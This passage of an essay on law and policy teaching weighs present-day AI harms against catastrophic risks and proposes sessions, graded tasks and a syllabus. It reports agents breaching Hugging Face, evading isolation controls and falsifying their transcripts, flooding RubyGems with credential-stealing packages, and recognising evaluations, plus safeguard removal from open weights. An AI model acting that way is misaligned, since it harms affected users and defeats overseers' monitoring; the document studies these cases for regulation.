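| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and in most comparisons concern about immediate harms stayed the same or rose slightly. The exception was study 2, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce this fall, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the unadjusted P value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Study 3 also deserves more weight because it was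 larger and its participants rated every statement, while those in study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

These experiments are good evidence that people who read about extinction don't stop caring about bias. They don't resolve how to divide class time, because a survey participant can rate both dangers a ten, but a teacher with 13 sessions has to split them between the two topics. The experiments also measured concern, while a course is supposed to build competence. A student could finish a course as worried about discrimination as before without having learned how to bring a discrimination claim. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to planning a syllabus because one item can rise only if another falls, but their main test of the distraction argument uses the ratings.

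Some readers overstate the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions neglect present harms when they set agendas, hire experts and distribute money. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A curriculum committee is one such institution, and five headlines are a poor model of how it makes decisions.

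Successive syllabi are better evidence on the second premise because they show which session a teacher gave up. At George Mason, for example, Ferraro and Jaffer revised their course without reducing its coverage of present-day harms. If a teacher makes room for a session on frontier models, the distraction objection holds for that course if the teacher cuts the only session on discrimination, but not if the teacher cuts one of three on copyright.

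### Whether the risk is too speculative to teach

Critics also argue that law and policy courses should deal with problems backed by evidence, and that catastrophic AI risk is backed only by forecasts and thought experiments. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* called the danger "purely hypothetical" in a report that Anchorage Daily News also published as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Some critics cited in the report thought claims about existential risk sounded more like religion than research.

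The philosopher Huw Price replied to both *Nature* and the *Post*. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make a seal fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers estimated it at about one in 100.

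Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. About three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day is roughly one in 10 million flights. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times Price's limit. The comparison is loose because it sets an accident rate from millions of flights against a guess about a single future event. Still, anyone who dismisses the risk has to claim great confidence that the researchers are wrong.

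One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a rule like this could justify almost any precaution, since anyone can invent a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts the point in general but answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That answer depends on how much trust the experts deserve, and Price acknowledges that major figures in the field disagree.

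Price's rule gives law teachers a useful comparison, though like other arguments from high stakes, it can't set the number of class sessions. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price notes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court accepts some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. Students could debate which standard a regulator should apply before blocking the release of a model, without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

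In 2023, Paul Edwards, who helped design Stanford's first-year class on human extinction, told the *Post* that AI would not take over the computers needed to end humanity because there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be for 20 or 30 years. Three years later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The attack fell far short of taking over the world's computers, but it weakens the claim that humans will direct every important step.

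### Whose account of AI students hear

*Nature*'s editors, in a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, criticized talk of doomsday for two reasons. First, they argued that the image of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between countries. This benefits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Second, they argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told *Nature* that industry leaders' letters draw boundaries around who counts as an expert. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) likewise attributes much of the reach of these warnings to a technology elite with enormous power over the conversation.

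This is an objection to a course only if students absorb the companies' view from the readings. Some reading lists include company documents. Students at Stanford, for example, read Anthropic's safety policy, but they also read an article on whether such policies work. Lawyers often read statements by people with an interest in the outcome, and they learn to look for what those people leave out.

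The claim that talk of catastrophe weakens regulation has not held up well. Since 2023, concern about catastrophe has led to frontier AI laws in several American states. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The editors' point about competition between countries is more relevant to teaching, because some national security courses focus on this competition and neglect loss of control.

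*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* questions the companies' sincerity, arguing that industry leaders should shut down their data centres if they believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone. This argument is effective against anyone who holds that belief and keeps building, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the danger is ten years away, or against the academics who signed the statement. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 AI professors behind the warning.

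A teacher can check the complaint that a narrow group defines the subject. The rubric that Andrews and colleagues wrote for courses on fairness includes the diversity of the authors assigned. The teacher could apply that criterion to the catastrophic-risk readings and also count how many of their authors work for AI developers. If most do, the teacher can add independent authors without dropping the topic.

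The *Post* report, republished by Anchorage Daily News, gives the most detail about donors. It says the foundation Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars to develop talent to fight rogue AI. Leaders of student groups could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Edwards and Steve Luby, the professor of medicine who taught the extinction class with him, received more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. The initiative supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group.

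This shows that donors paid for activity on campus, though it's hard to show that any grant changed a syllabus. The objection also depends on the premise that donors' support makes a subject less worthy of class time, which would count against much of what universities teach. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told the *Post* that the foundation funded work on theoretical risks partly because others were neglecting them. A fairer test is who chose the readings and whether critics could influence the choice. The Stanford student group did poorly on this test, because its founder, Gabriel Mukobi, wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", the people most likely to challenge its curriculum.

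### Objections to teaching mainly present-day harms

A familiar complaint about courses on present-day harms is that they train students for older statutes. Critics argue that graduates will work for decades and that new duties will mostly concern frontier models and their customers, so students who learn only discrimination, privacy and consumer law will not be ready. Hernandez, who wants AI companies' customers to examine their suppliers more closely, writes that most law firms advising on frontier AI deals would focus on intellectual property or privacy clauses. This supports the complaint, but it is an opinion based on experience in the technology industry.

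Continuing education for lawyers has a similar emphasis. UC Law SF's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026) describes a course for attorneys on the technology, governance, intellectual property, privacy and the risks of deploying AI tools. Berkman Klein Center's *AI and law professional learning program debuts* (2025) describes a two-and-a-half-day executive course at Harvard that brought in experts on privacy, copyright and health law and included a case about who owns a song made with AI. Lawyers who don't study frontier risk at university may therefore not encounter it in later training either. But the organisers presumably offer what lawyers will pay to learn, which suggests that there is still plenty of demand for teaching on present-day harms.

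Old statutes are also more useful than the complaint implies. Ryan Calo told Solove's panel that consumer protection law uses moral words such as "unfair" because the public thought it immoral that big companies were getting away with misconduct. The same words now apply to frontier developers. Rules written for frontier AI have been less stable, so a course that teaches the details of this year's statute may become outdated sooner than one that teaches the law of deception.

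The complaint is more convincing about knowledge of AI than about statutes. Uuk reports that European officials presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research at the November meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum. A new official who had studied only bias and privacy could follow the legal procedure at such a meeting but would struggle to judge the evidence.

Another objection is that public policy schools teach nuclear strategy and pandemic preparedness without waiting for the next disaster, so they should treat a comparable AI risk the same way. Levine made the comparison with pandemics in the *Post*, noting that Open Philanthropy's work on them had also seemed theoretical until the coronavirus emerged. In a rare example of equal treatment, Edwards and Luby taught AI alongside pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear winter in their Stanford class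 on extinction.

The analogy with nuclear war and pandemics is weaker when it comes to evidence. Governments have used nuclear weapons, and pandemics have killed people throughout history, so students can start from real events and rates. AI catastrophes have no comparable record to help estimate their probability, which makes a large difference to any ranking by expected harm. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 that AI kills a million people means 1,000 expected deaths a year, while a chance of one in 100,000 means 10. The first figure would rank AI above many dangers that governments already regulate, and the second would rank it below most of them. To be consistent, a policy school must therefore examine catastrophic AI risk with the same methods, including arguments about uncertain probabilities, but it need not give the subject equal time.

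### Leaving frontier risk to student groups and outside programmes

If schools don't teach frontier risk, people who want to study it will turn to outside programmes. Those who object to this say the programmes reach few people, attract those who are already persuaded, and use materials that scholars haven't vetted.

Events at Stanford support all three claims. In September 2022 Mukobi emailed students an invitation to a student-led, for-credit seminar on AI safety, offering free boba tea to anyone who came to the introduction. By the following summer about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses. Student leaders elsewhere could use AI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that an OpenAI employee had developed. Edwards found the writing in the movement's online forums very readable, but worried that comments there were replacing expert review. He described "a kind of alternate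 universe where the academic world is being cut out".

The European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, the five-day bootcamp that Hernandez co-led, avoided some of these problems. ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, organised it with the company EquiStamp in East Sussex, England, in September 2026. Hernandez says the organisers wanted people who already worked in law, compliance or risk and had little or no experience of AI safety events or effective altruism, a movement that promotes doing the most good and has directed many students towards AI risk. The seminar therefore did not recruit from the usual clubs, although anyone who gives up five days for a residential course on frontier AI is probably already interested in the subject.

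The seminar's main limitation was its size. It had 19 participants, one fewer than Stanford Law School's national security class admits. LawAI's *Cambridge Forum on Law and AI* describes another five-day event, for law students, professionals and academics, which focused on EU law in its first year. Several such events a year would still reach far fewer people than required sessions in general AI law courses.

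Short programmes are also limited in what they can teach. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp*, a participant's account of a seven-day course, is mostly positive, but the author did not follow some of the deeper material and warns that seven days are not enough to prepare anyone for alignment research. By the end, the author was applying for a policy fellowship and for jobs in AI governance. That is a success for a programme meant to bring people into the field, but a university course should be just as useful to a student who finishes it unconvinced.

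Teaching outside the curriculum can also lead to university courses. Edwards told the *Post* that a postdoctoral fellow would teach a class on alignment in Stanford's computer science department the following term, as "a regular Stanford class". Students and clubs had helped show demand, and the university then took responsibility for the teaching. But few law students will enrol in a computer science course, so law schools would have to offer their own.

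### Whether the division itself is false

Some scholars reject the choice between the two emphases. They argue that present-day harms and catastrophic risks share causes, that one can lead to the other, and that many of the same policies would reduce both. On this view, a course that separates the two would teach a mistake. Brauner and Chan argue that addressing current problems could help prevent threats of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing AI could worsen other known sources of existential risk, without assuming superintelligence. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on path dependence, the idea that decisions about a technology today may limit later options.

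Levine gave the simplest version of the shared-cause claim when he told the *Post* that algorithmic racism and rogue AI both stem from systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. This is true of some cases, but a lender's software can predict defaults exactly as its programmers wanted and still discriminate, because it learned from decades of unequal lending. A model that helps a user make a pathogen is doing what the user asked. Levine's description fits loss of control best and power concentration worst, since concentrating power may depend on an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly.

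In their survey experiments, Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which groups answers that vary together, and found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. People evidently think of the two as different things, which suggests that students will not see the connections unless a teacher explains them. The finding doesn't show that the risks have separate causes. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or".

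Teachers can avoid the division by asking the same questions about every harm. In slides on AI policy, Curl asks what the harm is, which companies or users the law could make responsible, what tools already exist and how new laws could fill the gaps. The list of harms includes deepfakes, bias, privacy, economic inequality, security threats and psychological harm. Curl treats concentration of power separately, as something to consider when designing any new policy. But the list doesn't mention loss of control, so a single framework can still leave out a risk, as a divided syllabus can.

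Some events for practitioners also combine the two framings. The *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* pairs each lawyer with a technical AI safety researcher. In one challenge, teams work through EU regulation and a chain of contracts to decide who should pay when a deployed system produces discriminatory results: the company that built the underlying model, the software firm that adapted it or the broker that used it. Students who learned to trace responsibility this way could do the same after an AI-assisted cyberattack.

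Another criticism is that both framings reflect the concerns of rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither existential risk nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. One of its examples is Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem even before large language models. A course could give equal time to both groups of risks and still draw every case from the United States and Europe. Adding one Kenyan case would let students ask whose losses count as catastrophic, though it wouldn't correct the imbalance.

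Teachers who reject the division between catastrophic risk and present-day harms still have to allocate time to each. A session that uses one hiring case to introduce both discrimination and loss of control will usually cover each less thoroughly than a separate session would. Combining subjects works best when they share a legal question, such as who must report a failure, and worst when they share only the word "risk".

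### What students think

There is little public evidence about students' objections to law and policy courses, and most of it comes from people who chose to speak or to join a group. At Stanford, Edwards expected first-year students to worry most about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some were more concerned about AI destroying humanity. The worry that teachers or donors impose catastrophic risk on students doesn't fit this case, because these students were pushing a sceptical teacher towards it. But they had chosen a class about extinction, so they can't represent law students who take a general course on AI.

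A more recent student view fits neither emphasis. In The Stanford Daily's *Ache of Home* (2026), a columnist complains that people at Stanford almost never ask whether they should take part in the culture of AI. The columnist doesn't expect chatbots to end humanity and praises some uses of AI, such as detecting cancer early. The column is about university life, not course content, so it isn't a call for more sessions on present-day harms.

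How the public responds to messages about AI is also an uncertain guide to how students will respond. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. This gives teachers some reason to begin a session on catastrophic risk with something closer to students' experience, although students already have readings, discussions and a grade to keep them engaged, and the course isn't meant to mobilise them.

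Even formal evaluations of courses can leave students out. Andrews and colleagues, for example, gave their AI reviewer four roles, none of which was a student. Real student evaluations would be better evidence, and Harvard Law School keeps an archive of them alongside syllabi and exams. But the usual questions about whether the teacher was clear or the workload fair would reveal little about how students view a course's emphasis. It would be more useful to ask them at the end of term which session they would give up for another week on discrimination, and which for another week on loss of control.

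## How to teach the three catastrophic risks as policy problems

In a good session on algorithmic bias, students learn how the harm happens, examine measurements and an ongoing case, and choose between remedies. Teachers can build sessions on loss of control, weapons uplift and power concentration to the same standard, but they will have to collect material from more places and, for power concentration, take most of the law from older fields.

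### A session on biased hiring software

Software can discriminate even if nobody intends it to. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn the preferences behind them, even without data on an applicant's race, age or health, because other facts in the application can indicate them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools, which other companies use to sort applications, can reject people over gaps in their work history that result from illness or disability.

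A class can take the rulings in this case one at a time. The plaintiffs sued in 2023. In a 2025 order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court granted preliminary certification to a proposed nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over whom the platform had not recommended since September 2020. In March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, so they don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In June, Lin let claims under California law and federal disability law go ahead, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The court did not decide in any of these rulings whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its technology assesses only qualifications.

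Students can read two audits from 2026 for measured evidence. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American jobs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, only the White applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant in 443. That gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among big American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

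In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked each model to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions and rank four candidates at a time. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places in the rankings, as large as any demographic effect they measured in that task.

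These results make the session harder to teach but more useful. A student who cites a finding from 2023 may be describing a bias that current models no longer have, or one that has changed direction. Neither audit tested Workday's product. Both compared applicants with the same work history, so they could not have detected discrimination based on employment gaps.

Students then choose a remedy. Private lawsuits can compensate victims, but many applicants never learn that software screened them. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts that federal agencies will bring few or no new disparate-impact cases, which would leave more enforcement to states and private plaintiffs. A city can require audits, as New York has since 2023, but Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that the rule would have to specify the audit's design.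 For the graded task, students could draft a two-page audit rule that states which formats the auditor must test and how large a gap would require the employer to act.

### Loss of control

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were looking for information that would raise their test scores. A class can use the breach to study the mechanism behind this kind of failure, which Kolt explains through Goodhart's law. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Law students know a version of it from corporate law, where managers whose pay depends only on profit may pursue it in ways that hurt everyone else.

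LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds the details that a class needs for legal analysis. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. They got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another, and some falsified their own transcripts. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

The policy question is what a developer must report after such an event, and who can make it stop. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The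 European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. The internal model wasn't on that market, although a second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, became publicly available on 9 July.

OpenAI reported the breach to the Commission's AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A class can compare the two incidents and ask whether the Act's wording required OpenAI to report either.

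Students can then try to write a better definition. LawAI recommends that California replace SB 53's injury thresholds with events engineers can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. Developers would report these events whether or not anyone was hurt. The state could also demand records and testimony, and tell a developer which questions to investigate.

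A duty to report doesn't give anyone the power to order a halt, so the class should also ask who has that power. The developer's managers can stop a test if they know about it. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But a recall suits a product on the market better than a test inside a data centre. A court can issue an injunction, but only after someone has learned of the danger and brought a case. A president or governor with emergency powers could act fastest, but could also misuse them.

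Evaluations are the other main instrument, and the hiring audit from the bias session shows how they can go wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to choose the purpose of a request from a list. The models identified every obvious bias test, but they also labelled 70% of the disguised tests and 74% of the placebo tests as bias tests, even though the placebos contained no demographic comparison. When the models had to answer in their own words, only 2% of their answers about disguised tests mentioned fairness or bias. Students can see that the list suggested the answer. The same problem affects tests for loss of control. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts, and researchers can easily mismeasure how often the model recognises one.

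Opponents of wider reporting have a good case. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports and discourage developers from looking for problems. In response, LawAI would require reasonable detection procedures and consider a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions if they report. A safe harbor would also protect some careless companies, so students have to decide how much carelessness they would accept in exchange for information.

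For the graded task, the teacher can invent an incident in which a model copies its own weights to a second server inside the company, does no damage, and goes unnoticed for two days. Students decide whether EU or California law requires a report. They then rewrite one of the two definitions in under 100 words, and name the person who could have ordered a halt and the legal basis for the order.

### Weapons uplift

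Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet and other ordinary sources. Readers often mistake "no significant difference" for "no uplift". Suppose 2 of 20 teams without AI produce a workable plan, and 4 of 20 teams with AI do. The success rate has doubled, but chance alone would often produce a gap that size, so the researchers would report no significant difference.

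The hiring audit shows a better approach. Before running their extended tests, Vohra and Ravikiran used an earlier study to choose the size of ranking penalty they wanted to rule out, 0.067 places. Their data ruled out a penalty that large in hiring, but their tests in lending and triage were too imprecise to do so. A regulator could likewise decide in advance how much extra help to a novice would be unacceptable, then require a trial large enough to rule it out.

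This distinction reconciles two findings that might seem to conflict. The RAND study on Princeton's reading list, published in January 2024, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Students should read both, along with the newest trial available when the term begins. They need the sample sizes, scoring method and conclusions, but not the laboratory protocols. The teacher should tell them not to test chatbots with dangerous questions.

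The policy question is what a developer must show before it releases such a model, and whether the answer changes if it publishes the weights. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment on a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. For about $200, researchers removed the safeguards that had stopped it from helping with a pandemic virus. The experiment is too old to show what current models can do, but it shows why publishing weights is a different decision from selling access. A company that sells access can add a filter or close an account later.

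Open weights let outside researchers examine a model, let small companies adapt it, and keep a few large developers from deciding who may use advanced AI. Supporters and opponents disagree mainly about the marginal effect, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already get from the internet or other models. A national ban does little about weights that a foreign developer publishes.

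Arbel and colleagues argue that governments should regulate AI technology itself, starting during research and development, as well as its individual uses. Weapons uplift supports their argument better than most subjects do. A law on hiring software can regulate the employer who uses it. But someone who uses a model to plan an attack is already committing a crime and won't comply with AI regulations, so the developer is the last law-abiding party who can act.

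That last claim leaves out the companies that sell synthetic DNA. They can check orders for dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. Arbel and colleagues concede that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making and using a biological weapon. A critic can argue that governments should control the materials instead of the models, since a check on DNA orders works no matter which model the attacker used. This is the best counter-argument to assign because it accepts that the danger is real and disputes only how to reduce it.

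A class could apply Kolt's principle of diversification, under which regulators should combine safeguards that don't fail for the same reason. For example, if model filters and DNA screening each miss 10% of attackers, only 1% get past both when the failures are unrelated, but 10% do when the same trick defeats both.

For the graded task, students write a three-page memo to the head of a named agency on whether a developer may publish a model's weights after an inconclusive uplift trial. They must recommend publication, restricted access or a larger trial, and state what result would change their minds.

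### Power concentration

Teachers can start from a recent case, since no frontier AI statute gives them a definition. On 26 March 2026, Judge Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley*, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* connects the dispute to arguments over lethal autonomous weapons, AI in intelligence work, and contract terms that permit "any lawful use". The injunction is temporary, so teachers should check for later rulings.

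Students can describe the case as a court and a company restraining the executive branch, or as an unelected company limiting what an elected government could do with a tool. The class can then discuss who should be able to overrule a government that controls powerful AI, and who should be able to overrule a company that does.

The abstract of a talk at the Law and Technology Workshop lists five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the American presidency:

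- new emergency powers to deal with AI crises;
- near-perfect automated enforcement of the law;
- domination of public information through AI-made propaganda;
- national security decisions too fast for human review;
- direct control of the executive branch through AI that acts for the president.

Under the "unitary executive" theory, the president may direct everyone in the executive branch, but no president can supervise every decision its officials make. Officials therefore keep some discretion, and can delay or object. An AI system that applied the president's preferences to every decision would remove much of this practical limit on the president's control without any change in the law. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) considers how a model centred on the Oval Office could affect decisions, records and the constitutional limits on the president.

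In a lecture published by LawAI, the speaker argues that these mechanisms build on powers presidents already have and fit within current constitutional doctrine. This helps explain why the law is so hard to find. If every step is lawful, a court has no violation to stop. Federal courts also require a plaintiff with a concrete injury, and it is hard for one person to sue over the government as a whole becoming harder to resist.

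In the corporate route, a developer's leaders control the most capable models and answer to nobody outside the company. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) discusses the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can change it at any time, and no outside body can hold the company to it. A class can compare this arrangement with the older bodies of law that might provide a check.

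| Field of law | What it can restrain | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law | A president who acts without legal authority | Congress may already have granted the power; private companies are mostly outside the Constitution's limits |
| Antitrust law | Mergers and exclusionary conduct that create or protect a monopoly | A company may lawfully win a market by building a better model |
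| Corporate law | Directors who are disloyal to the company or careless with it | Directors' duties mainly protect the company and its shareholders, and a founder may control the votes |

The natural case for constitutional law is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the nation's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest against Congress's will. Students can apply these categories to a presidential order to seize a data centre or to replace an agency's officials with an AI model.

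The class can assess the new approval procedure that LawAI proposes for government deployments of AI. It borrows "advice and consent", the Constitution's term for the Senate's role in approving treaties and senior appointments. Its advantage is that lawmakers can adopt it without first agreeing on every use of AI they would forbid.

Opponents of such a check can argue that elected leaders should control the bureaucracy, and that AI could make government faster and more consistent. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* contains conflicting views on how far government should use AI, including some that favour an expansive role. Much of the disagreement is over whether an official's ability to delay or refuse protects citizens or merely obstructs the people they elected. Students' answers may depend on whether the official is refusing to make an illegal arrest or to provide a new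 benefit for the poor.

The graded task uses a hypothetical in which a president orders an agency to let an AI model choose which taxpayers to audit, following confidential instructions from the White House. Half the class writes a brief seeking an injunction, for which they must find a plaintiff with an injury. The other half defends the order. Each student then drafts one paragraph of a statute that would have required someone other than the president to approve the order.

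### Liability when the probability is disputed

Tort law can bring all three risks into a course, though it fits loss of control best. Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages to deal with disasters that no developer could pay for. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he points out that a victim must usually prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and that courts don't count "not building the system" as one. He therefore also proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence.

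Suppose that an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers and deceives patients into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. A system that deceives people to reach its goal might have done something far worse, so the damages should also reflect the disaster that could have happened. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the punitive award to one plaintiff is:

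S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of uncompensable harm, and E_A is its average across all compensable injuries. The last fraction gives developers less reason to prevent only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits.

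Everything depends on N, a probability multiplied by a loss. An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A regulator is deciding whether to require six months of extra testing before a model's release, which would cost $400 million and halve the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe without testing | Expected loss without testing | Expected loss that testing prevents | Worth $400 million? |
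|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| 0.4% | $800 million | $400 million | Break-even |
| 0.01% | $20 million | $10 million | No |

If one expert says 5% and another says 0.01%, the regulator has no obvious way to reconcile them. The ordinary average is about 2.5%, which mostly reflects the higher estimate and makes testing worth $2.5 billion. The geometric mean, which is the same factor away from each estimate, is about 0.22% and makes testing worth only $224 million. The policy therefore depends on which average the regulator uses. In a lawsuit, the same disagreement would change N, and with it the punitive damages, by a factor of 500.

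Kolt discusses what regulators can do when they can't assign probabilities, a situation called Knightian uncertainty. One option is the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. In this example, testing makes the catastrophe less likely but no smaller, so the worst case with testing is $200.4 billion, slightly worse than without it. If banning the model could cost society at most $30 billion in lost benefits, a regulator following maximin would ban it, however unlikely the catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies, considers the rule a poor guide to most policy but useful in cases of this kind. Kolt recommends only that regulators give more weight to worst cases, and doesn't specify how much more.

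The calculation is still useful in class because it narrows what students need to argue about. They only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 0.4%, not on an exact figure. They can also question whether testing would halve the risk. If testing cut the risk by only a tenth, the break-even probability would rise to 2%.

Weil's proposal would probably require legislation, because existing law generally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. Weil also acknowledges, in a piece published by LawAI, that liability works badly when companies are racing one another or when smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a disaster. Compulsory insurance might partly make up for these weaknesses, because an insurer would assess the danger before the model ran. Harvard College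 (2026) lists a talk in which Weil was to propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Both sides take frontier risk seriously, so students can focus their debate on which instrument would work.

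### Dividing a 13-session term

Giving each risk its own week is the easiest arrangement to prepare, and it lets a guest teach a complete topic. But students may not notice that the same legal tools apply to several risks, and a teacher who falls behind can drop a week without disturbing the others.

The alternative is to organise the term by legal instrument and teach a present-day case and a catastrophic one under each. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) give a reason for this in *Mapping AI Policy*. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the press used the same label for laws on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems. Sorting the laws by where and how they intervene is more informative. Pairing the cases sacrifices some depth and takes more preparation. It works well for incident reporting, because students can compare the duty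 to report a data breach with the duty to report an escaped model. It is harder to use for limits on presidential power, since few familiar consumer or discrimination cases raise the same question.

Structured debates between camps, as in Harvard's AI Triad course, ensure that students hear objections, but debates about whether AI is dangerous can easily become contests between worldviews. Students learn more law by debating a specific bill or remedy. A class can still set out the broader disagreement in its first session. At Stanford, Persily and colleagues assigned Helen Toner's 20-page *Unresolved Debates about the Future of AI* alongside the two rival forecasts.

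The plan below mainly pairs cases by instrument, keeps a few separate sessions for subjects that need them, and ends with a debate.

| Session | Instrument or question | Present-day material | Catastrophic material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How models work; rival forecasts | Background | Background |
| 2 | Discrimination law | *Mobley v. Workday* | None |
| 3 | Audits and evaluations | Hiring audits | Tests for loss of control |
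| 4 | Incident reporting | Data breaches | Hugging Face and RubyGems |
| 5 | Orders to halt | None | Loss of control |
| 6 | Privacy law | Facial recognition | None |
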